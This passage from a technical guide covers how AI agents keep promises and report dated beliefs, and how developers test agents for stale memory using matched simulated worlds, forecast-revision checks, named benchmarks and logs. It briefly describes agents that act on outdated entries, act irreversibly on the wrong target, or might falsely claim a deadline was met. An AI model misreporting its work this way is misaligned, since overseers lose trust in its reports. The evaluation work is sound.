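If the agent's own manager tells it to stop buying, it should stop. Someone then has to tell the head of sales, who is still expecting stock, and the agent should offer to do it. If keeping the promise becomes impossible, the agent no longer has to deliver by 10 April, but it still owes an explanation. If supplier A then finds stock nearby, the agent should ask before it revives the promise, because the customer may have bought elsewhere.

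Agents could avoid some of this by promising less. For example, an agent could promise to tell the head of sales by 28 March when the stock will arrive, which depends almost entirely on the agent, instead of promising that the stock will arrive by 10 April, which depends on a supplier, a warehouse and a lorry. If the head of sales needs a promise about the arrival date itself, the agent should mention what it depends on when making it.

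### Reporting a belief with its date

Suppose somebody asks the agent on 20 April how long supplier A takes to deliver, and the agent has heard nothing since the email of 26 February. If it answers "12 days", it presents a two-month-old figure as current. "Probably about 12 days" is hardly better, because it suggests that only the exact number is in doubt. A more honest answer would be, "Supplier A quoted 12 days on 26 February. I haven't checked since, and terms like these often change within two months. I can ask today."

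The answer gives the figure, its source and date, when it was last checked, and what the agent can do about the doubt. If the agent has a usable change rate, it can add that there is roughly a 41% chance the delivery time has changed. It shouldn't write "still 12 days", because "still" implies a recent check. It also shouldn't write "as of 20 April" just because it read its notes that day.

Reports that nothing has happened need the same care. "I found no tariff announcement in the official gazette on 18 April" describes the result of a search, which supports the broader claim "There is no tariff" only up to that date.

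A sentence needs a date only when the fact it states could plausibly have changed and the reader might act differently if it had. Somebody who asks for the supplier's name doesn't want to know when the agent last confirmed it.

### What developers have published

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026 version) covers parts of this. Anthropic asks Claude to be *calibrated*, which means expressing no more and no less confidence than it has. The standards it lists for a good professional include doing what one has said one will do and being honest about what one did and didn't do. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask people questions without stopping all work while it waits. When it writes notes to itself, it should make any approvals in them easy to verify, which would help an agent confirm that somebody had released it from a promise.

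OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 version) lists outdated information and predictions about the future among the kinds of uncertainty a model may need to express. Under its rules for agents that work on their own, the user and the agent should agree on the scope of the work, including a time or condition after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. This limits how long an agent can follow an old plan unchecked. A renewal date is also a natural time to review the forecasts the plan depends on, though the rule doesn't require it.

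Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal (September 2026). Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Under these rules, an agent ordered to stop must do so even if it has promised stock to the sales team, but the rules don't cover who should tell the team.

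The versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents described here leave out most of the details. Neither has a rule that an agent should give the date it last checked a belief, or a test for when to reopen a plan. They also don't specify how early an agent should warn somebody that it may break a promise, or who can release it from a promise to a person who isn't its user. An agent could follow both documents and still not warn the head of sales until 9 April that the stock won't arrive on the 10th.

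## Testing an agent for stale beliefs

Suppose a developer gives the purchasing agent dated notes and a rule for re-checking them, and wants to know whether it now relies less on outdated entries. The agent's ordinary work won't show this clearly, because a late order in April may result from an outdated delivery time or a misread stock level, and an on-time order could mean only that nothing had changed. The developer needs to know what the same agent would have done if the delivery time had stayed the same.

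### Building matched pairs of worlds

A simulated world can answer that, because the developer can run it twice. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a scenario in which the right action depends on one entry. For example, with 850 units in stock, the agent should wait if supplier A delivers in 12 days and order today if it takes 20.
2. Make two copies of the world and change the delivery time in one of them, without any message, error or new file that reveals the change.
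3. Have a program confirm that the agent's instructions, notes and messages are identical in both copies.
4. Run the agent in each copy with the same model, tools and budget, and save every message and tool call.
5. Score each action against the facts of its own copy.

To test an agent's awareness of time, the developer keeps the notes and facts the same and changes only the clock. Su and colleagues did this with the appointments in their tests, and Cheng and colleagues did it with the gaps in their test conversations.

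One control is a copy of the task with a harmless change, such as a new price for a product the agent isn't buying. If the agent drops its delivery estimate in that copy, it is reacting to any change, relevant or not. Ren and Zhang built such copies for 678 of their tasks, and their checked memory never wrongly set an entry aside in 3,271 opportunities. In a separate simulation, a broader check that compared far more than the answer depended on wrongly set entries aside 41.3% of the time on one type of question.

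In the changed copies of Ren and Zhang's tasks, the success rate of agents with an ordinary memory fell from 78.4% in the three runs before the change to 18.4% in the three after it. In the unchanged copies, it rose from 78.6% to 83.4% over the same runs, as the agents reused what they had learned. Compared with the unchanged copies, the change lowered the success rate by about 65 percentage points. Without that comparison, the measured loss would have been 60 points. Agents with no memory, the other control, lost 2.8 points by the same calculation. Old notes can't explain that loss, so the changed tasks were probably slightly harder.

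### Recording where the agent goes wrong

The developer can't tell from a wrong order alone what to fix, because the agent may never have checked the delivery time, or it may have read "20 days" and ignored it. The developer should therefore record six things in each run. The counts below are invented for a test with 100 changed copies.

| What the agent did | Evidence in the saved run | Copies out of 100 |
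|---|---|---|
| Noticed the time | It calls the clock or mentions the entry's age | 95 |
| Checked | It opens supplier A's page or writes to the supplier | 63 |
| Obtained the new fact | "20 days" appears in a tool's result | 61 |
| Believed it | It answers "20 days" when asked | 60 |
| Acted on it | It orders today | 58 |
| Updated what depended on it | It raises the reorder threshold from 500 to 800 | 33 |

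This agent most often fails by noticing the time without checking, or by placing the order without correcting the plan, so better search tools would hardly help it. Testers should ask what the agent believes in a copy of the session after it has acted, because asking earlier would remind it to check.

Scoring only one of these stages can mislead. Murshed compared two memory systems that returned the same top result for every question. Their final answer scores still differed by at least 29.5 points when the model reading the results wasn't given the results' dates.

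In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested separately whether a model can find a change and whether it looks for one. They collected 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office that occurred between February and June 2026, after the training data of the eight tested models ended. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as whether a certain computer scientist is alive, and an indirect one, such as which veteran computer scientists could write a foreword. They kept an indirect question only if the model, with search switched off, recommended the person in all three attempts. If the model then left the person out when it could search, it had probably learned of the death.

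At high reasoning effort, models nearly always answered the direct questions about deaths correctly. With each company's own search tool, accuracy was typically 27.5 percentage points lower on the indirect questions than on the direct ones. Most of these failures happened because the model didn't run a relevant search. In 13 of 15 set-ups with a common search tool, at least three quarters of the failures on deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 didn't search for 23% of these questions, but it did about as well as other models when it searched at least twice.

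### A worked example with 100 pairs

Suppose the developer has run the purchasing agent on 100 pairs of worlds that vary the product, the supplier and the wording. The results are again invented.

| | Right in the changed copy | Wrong in the changed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the unchanged copy | 58 | 30 |
| Wrong in the unchanged copy | 4 | 8 |

The agent was right in 88 unchanged copies and 62 changed ones, so the silent change lowered its accuracy by 26 points. In the 30 pairs at the top right, it waited in both copies. In the four at the bottom left, it ordered early in both, so it was right about the changed copy only by luck. In the eight at the bottom right, it made unrelated mistakes, such as ordering the wrong product. The fairest single score is the number of pairs it got right in both copies, which is 58, because an agent that always waits or always orders early would score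 zero.

The developer adds a re-checking rule, and the new version gets 70 pairs right. To judge whether the improvement could be luck, look only at the pairs on which the versions differ. Suppose the new version succeeds on 18 pairs that the old one failed, and fails on six that the old one got right. If the rule made no difference, each of these 24 pairs would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 is

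$$2 \times \frac{\binom{24}{0} + \binom{24}{1} + \dots + \binom{24}{6}}{2^{24}} \approx 0.023$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. An unpaired test of 58% against 70% would give a probability of about 0.08, because it would count differences in difficulty between scenarios as noise.

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's test to check whether written reasoning helped a model answer 50 questions about past conversations. Accuracy fell from 84% to 76% because reasoning corrected three answers but made seven correct ones wrong. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time, so the result doesn't show that reasoning did harm.

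The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the developer wrote ten scenarios and reworded each one ten times, the hundred pairs may provide little more evidence than ten independent pairs would.

### Four measures, and two agents that exploit them

The share of *actions resting on stale entries* is the proportion of actions that relied on an entry that was false at the time. It needs to be reported alongside the success rate. On tasks where Ren and Zhang's agents had to act, such as by sending a payment, agents with ordinary memory completed slightly more tasks after the change than agents with checked memory (43.3% against 40.6%). But in 16.8% of their runs, the agents with ordinary memory also did something irreversible to the wrong target.

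A *needless check* is one whose result couldn't have changed what the agent did next. Checks that find nothing new shouldn't all count as needless, since a check at 29% doubt finds no change 71% of the time and may still be worth making. Matched pairs alone can't measure needless checks, because the agent can't tell the two copies apart before it checks. The developer also has to add scenarios where checking is pointless, such as one with 2,000 units in stock.

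The *delay from change to revision* should account for cases where the agent never revises. An average over completed revisions leaves these out, so an agent that corrects some entries within a day and never corrects the rest would look fast. It's better to report the share of outdated entries that the agent has corrected 7, 30 and 90 days after the change.

*Calibration by age* compares the agent's confidence that its entries still hold with the share that do, separately for recent and old entries. These figures are invented:

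| Days since last check | Entries | Average confidence | Still true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 200 | 96% | 97% |
| 8–30 | 100 | 85% | 84% |
| 31–90 | 60 | 78% | 55% |

The table shows that the agent is far too confident in its oldest entries. The gap is small over all 360 entries, where its average confidence is 90% and 86% are true. Comparing confidence with accuracy requires a simulation in which facts change about as often as they do in reality. Matched pairs are unsuitable because the developer has made half of their critical facts false.

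Two crude agents show why all four measures are necessary.

| Measure | Never checks | Checks before every action |
|---|---|---|
| Actions resting on stale entries, changed copies | 100% | 0% |
| Delay from change to revision | Never revises | Ends at the next action |
| Needless checks | None | All checks with 2,000 units in stock |
| Calibration by age | Good if it lowers its confidence correctly | Few old entries to measure |

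A report needs both the top two rows and the bottom two, because constant checking looks best on the first pair and never checking looks best on the second. The developer can combine the measures by converting them to costs. In the earlier example, running out of stock cost 100 and a check cost 10. If 5% of entries are stale, never checking costs 5 per decision and always checking costs 10. If 41% are stale, never checking costs 41 and always checking still costs 10. A test set in which half the facts have changed will therefore make constant checking look better than it would be where facts rarely change, unless the developer weights the changed and unchanged copies by how often such changes happen in practice.

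### Testing a series of forecasts

A forecast has no correct value in the notes to compare it with, since nobody knows the true chance of a tariff. But a long record of changes can still reveal whether the agent revises too much or too little. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test for this in 2021. It compares two quantities for a forecast that starts at $p_0$ and ends at $p_T$:

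$$\text{movement} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - p_{t-1})^2 \qquad \text{fall in uncertainty} = p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)$$

Uncertainty here is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. As *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains, the two quantities must be equal on average for anyone who updates by Bayes' theorem, whatever kind of news arrives. The reason is a line of algebra. When a forecast moves from $p$ to $q$,

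$$(q-p)^2 = \big[p(1-p) - q(1-q)\big] + (1-2p)(q-p)$$

A good forecaster can't predict the direction of the next change in their forecast, or they would already have made it. The last term therefore averages zero, and the rest is the fall in uncertainty.

For example, the tariff forecast starts at 40% on 1 March, and the agent revises it on 20 April and again when the question closes on 9 June.

| What happens | Chance | Forecasts | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
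|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff by 20 April | 22.5% | 40%, 100% | 0.360 | 0.24 |
| Tariff between 20 April and 9 June | 17.5% | 40%, 22.5%, 100% | 0.630 | 0.24 |
| No tariff | 60% | 40%, 22.5%, 0% | 0.081 | 0.24 |
| **Average** | | | **0.24** | **0.24** |

Movement ranges from 0.081 to 0.630 even though the agent made no mistakes, so the test can't judge the agent on a single question. The developer has to average the results over many questions, including those that ended with a surprise. If the developer looked only at questions still open on 20 April, movement would be 0.03 and the fall in uncertainty 0.065, so a sound forecaster would seem to under-react.

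If the agent goes from 40% to 60% on a rumour and back to 40% when officials deny it, that adds 0.08 of movement without reducing its uncertainty. An agent that does this on question after question over-reacts. Too little movement on average would suggest under-reaction.

Random variation in a language model's forecasts also looks like over-reaction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test to language models and notes that independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $2\sigma^2$ to the movement at every step. If the noise has a standard deviation of five percentage points, 48 daily forecasts add 0.24, which would double the movement in the tariff example. The developer can estimate the noise by asking for the same forecast several times on the same evidence, then subtract its effect from the movement or average the answers.

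More seriously, a neglected forecast passes the test as long as it was calibrated when the agent made it. If an agent writes 40% and never revisits it, movement and the fall in uncertainty are both zero until the question closes. If the final step is included, the forecast jumps to 100% in 40% of cases and to 0% in the rest, so the average movement is $0.4 \times 0.36 + 0.6 \times 0.16 = 0.24$, which still equals the fall in uncertainty.

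The developer should therefore also compare standing forecasts with fresh ones. On randomly chosen days, a new session of the same agent researches the question without seeing the old forecast, and the software stores both forecasts until the outcome is known. If the fresh forecasts have clearly better Brier scores, the agent isn't keeping its standing ones up to date. For the neglected tariff forecast, the expected difference in Brier score on 20 April is about 0.03. Because scores on single questions vary so much, the developer would need about 180 independent questions like this one for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

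### Separating slow agents from outdated ones

Matched pairs show that a change did harm, but some failures have several possible causes that the recorded stages don't distinguish. An agent that acts too late may be slow, or it may have used old information when newer information was available. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, separated these causes for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They built five small tasks, such as clicking a moving balloon or typing a security code that expires, and ran each under three conditions:

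- **Paused:** The screen stays still while the agent thinks.
- **Replay:** The agent sees the screen change, but an action that was right at the start still counts.
- **Live:** The screen changes, and the action has to be right when it arrives.

If an agent does worse in Replay than in Paused, the changing screen confuses it. If it does well in Replay but badly in Live, it can handle the changing screen, but its actions arrive too late or are no longer correct when they arrive. One agent succeeded in 96% of Replay runs and 29% of Live runs.

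Speed explained only some of these failures. On the balloon task, an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B succeeded every time in Paused and Replay but never in Live, where its clicks met the deadline but landed where the balloon had been. Chen and Wang kept the timing identical but took the click position from the latest screen instead of the first, which raised success from 0% to 100%.

They also compared three ways of dealing with a change that happens while the agent is thinking. The table gives successes out of 100.

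| Change on the screen | Keep the action | Start thinking again | Update only the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves slowly (2 pixels a second) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves faster (4 pixels a second) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |

Starting again took so long that the balloon had moved. Updating the position wouldn't help when the right action changes, as in a task where a trading signal switches from one instruction to its opposite. These tasks last seconds, whereas supplier A's terms rarely change while the agent writes an email. The closest equivalent to the moving balloon is a quoted price, which the agent should check again just before sending the order, without reconsidering its choice of supplier.

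### Separating outdated answers from other mistakes

Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench to distinguish outdated answers about changed facts from answers that are wrong for other reasons. It has 234 scenarios about research, shopping and personal finance, spread over 18 to about 38 sessions, with 322 questions in total. A program generates each scenario as a sequence of changes and replays them to compute the correct answer. It also computes the answer an agent would reach by making a particular mistake, such as trusting the value mentioned most often. The scenarios state how facts depend on each other, whereas in Chao and colleagues' STALE the agent has to infer this. An agent that does well on StateMemBench but badly on STALE can probably apply a dependency it knows about, but has trouble finding one.

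These are the results for four set-ups that use DeepSeek-V4-Flash. StateMem is Fan and colleagues' own system, which marks replaced values and flags whatever depends on them.

| What the model works from | Correct | The expected mistake | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 14.9% | 64.0% | 21.1% |
| Mem0 | 17.7% | 59.9% | 22.4% |
| LightMem | 1.2% | 14.9% | 83.9% |
| StateMem | 36.3% | 49.1% | 14.6% |

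LightMem gave outdated answers least often, but only because it rarely gave a plausible answer at all. It would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only outdated answers.

Some scenarios test for the opposite fault by including information that could lead the agent to drop a value that still holds. On the longer scenarios of this kind, StateMem's flags on dependent facts lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points. Without those flags, it scored slightly higher overall, at 37.3%.

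Fan and colleagues also had models write out the history of each relevant value before answering. On 60 scenarios, this raised the accuracy of six memory and search systems by 32 to 67 points. To find out how much of the gain came from the extra text alone, they ran a control with notes of the same length but no histories. The histories accounted for 15 to 32 points of the gain.

The same researchers designed both the traps and StateMem, and they treat StateMem's lead as an upper bound. They also switched off the models' reasoning and used mostly small or inexpensive models, so the low scores are weak evidence of how the strongest agents of late 2026 would perform.

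### Testing expiry without a judging model

Some entries come with an exact expiry time, so code can check whether the agent used them too late. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 33 tasks involving things like download links and access tokens, which the agent has to copy exactly and use before they expire. In one task, three links last 10, 30 and 60 seconds and each download takes eight, so the agent has to start with the link that expires first. The benchmark uses a simulated clock and grades the agent from the server's log, so the agent can't pass by claiming it met the deadline.

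Wang and colleagues tested 38 models, three times on each task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 77.8%, though later models may do better. A newer version doesn't always score higher than the one before it. GPT-5 scored 70.7%, GPT-5.1 48.5% and GPT-5.2 74.8%.

ContractBench's overall score is a poor measure of staleness, because most of its tasks test exact copying as well as timing. GPT-5.1's additional failures were mainly in copying. Counting only the failures that ContractBench labels as expired or outdated gives a better measure of stale beliefs.

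### What can spoil the results

A test's answer key can also go stale. Ren and Zhang built their tasks on an existing set of simulated apps, whose original scoring would have marked correct behaviour as wrong after each change, so they recomputed the answers for every copy of every world. When they combined the real changes with supposedly harmless ones, the right answer was different in 40 of 678 tasks because the harmless changes to the contact list had interacted with swapped phone numbers. Tests based on real events also age when newer models' training data includes those events. For example, a model whose training data covers early 2026 may know about the deaths in BlindToChange without searching.

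A recent file date, a new item at the top of a list or the word "currently" in a question may be enough for the agent to guess that something has changed. Nakayashiki put a status line on every source record in both worlds, so that its presence revealed nothing, and used a program to verify that the opening prompts were identical. If the clock reads 20 April, every other date the agent can see has to be consistent with that, including those on emails and web pages. The developer should also clear the agent's memory between pairs. Otherwise the agent may learn that facts in the test change half the time, and start checking everything.

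Judging models make mistakes, and these matter most when the real failure rate is low. If 2% of an agent's answers are outdated and a judge is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, the measured rate will be nearly 7%. How often a model agrees with people also depends on what it is judging. In BlindToChange, the judge agreed with a person on at least 98.5% of the answers. A model that sorted failures by cause agreed with people on 98.1% of those about deaths but 81.2% of those about officeholders. Fan and colleagues had two models judge the same 36 failures on LongMemEval. One attributed 63.9% of them to outdated or incomplete use of the facts and the other 55.6%, but they agreed on only 44.4%, which is the figure the researchers reported. Where an order, a payment or a file shows what the agent did, code should do the scoring.

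Short tests may also be a poor substitute for months of work. Moving the clock from March to June doesn't produce the hundreds of notes, half-finished tasks and repeated summaries that an agent would have accumulated by then. StateMemBench's longest conversations run to about 15,000 tokens, and Ren and Zhang's agents repeated a task at most ten times. A developer can make a short test more realistic by loading a memory store from months of real work and replaying the emails and price changes from that period. A few tests should still run in real time, to check whether the version that does best on short tests also does best on long ones.

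### What to log once the agent is working

In real use, the developer has no unchanged copy to compare with and isn't told when a fact became false. The developer can still estimate most of the measures from a good log.

| When | What to log | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | The entries it relied on, their versions and ages, and its confidence in each | Actions resting on stale entries; calibration by age |
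| The agent checks | The entry, the options it was weighing, the result and the cost | Needless checks |
| The agent revises an entry | The old and new values, and when the change happened, the evidence became available and the agent read it | Delay |
| The agent revises or re-checks a forecast | The probability and the evidence it includes | Movement; comparison with fresh forecasts |
| A deadline passes | Whether the agent kept the promise, and when it gave notice | Broken promises and late warnings |

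Recording separate times shows where a delay arose. Supplier A closed its warehouse on 20 March and the agent corrected its estimate on 25 March. If the supplier's message also arrived on the 25th, only an earlier check could have shortened the delay. If the message arrived on the 21st, it went unread for four of the five days. Chen and Wang similarly recommend that agents that work on screens have separate times recorded for the change, the observation, the final decision and the action's arrival. Often nobody knows when a fact changed. The log should then give the last time somebody confirmed the old value and the first time anybody saw the new one, since the change happened between the two.

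The agent's reasoning is worth saving but can't replace a record of its actions. In Su and colleagues' experiments, agents often noted that a date had passed and then gave advice that ignored that fact.

The agent's own checks are also a biased sample of its memory store, because it chooses which entries to check. Each month, the developer should have a person or a separate program check a random sample, including entries the agent hasn't used for a long time. If eight out of 100 are wrong, then probably between 4% and 15% of the whole store is wrong. The developer should also rerun the matched pairs whenever the model, the instructions or the memory software changes, since GPT-5.1's result shows how much worse an agent can perform after an upgrade.

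When an audit or check finds a stale entry, somebody should search the log for everything the agent did based on that entry after it became outdated, including any promises.
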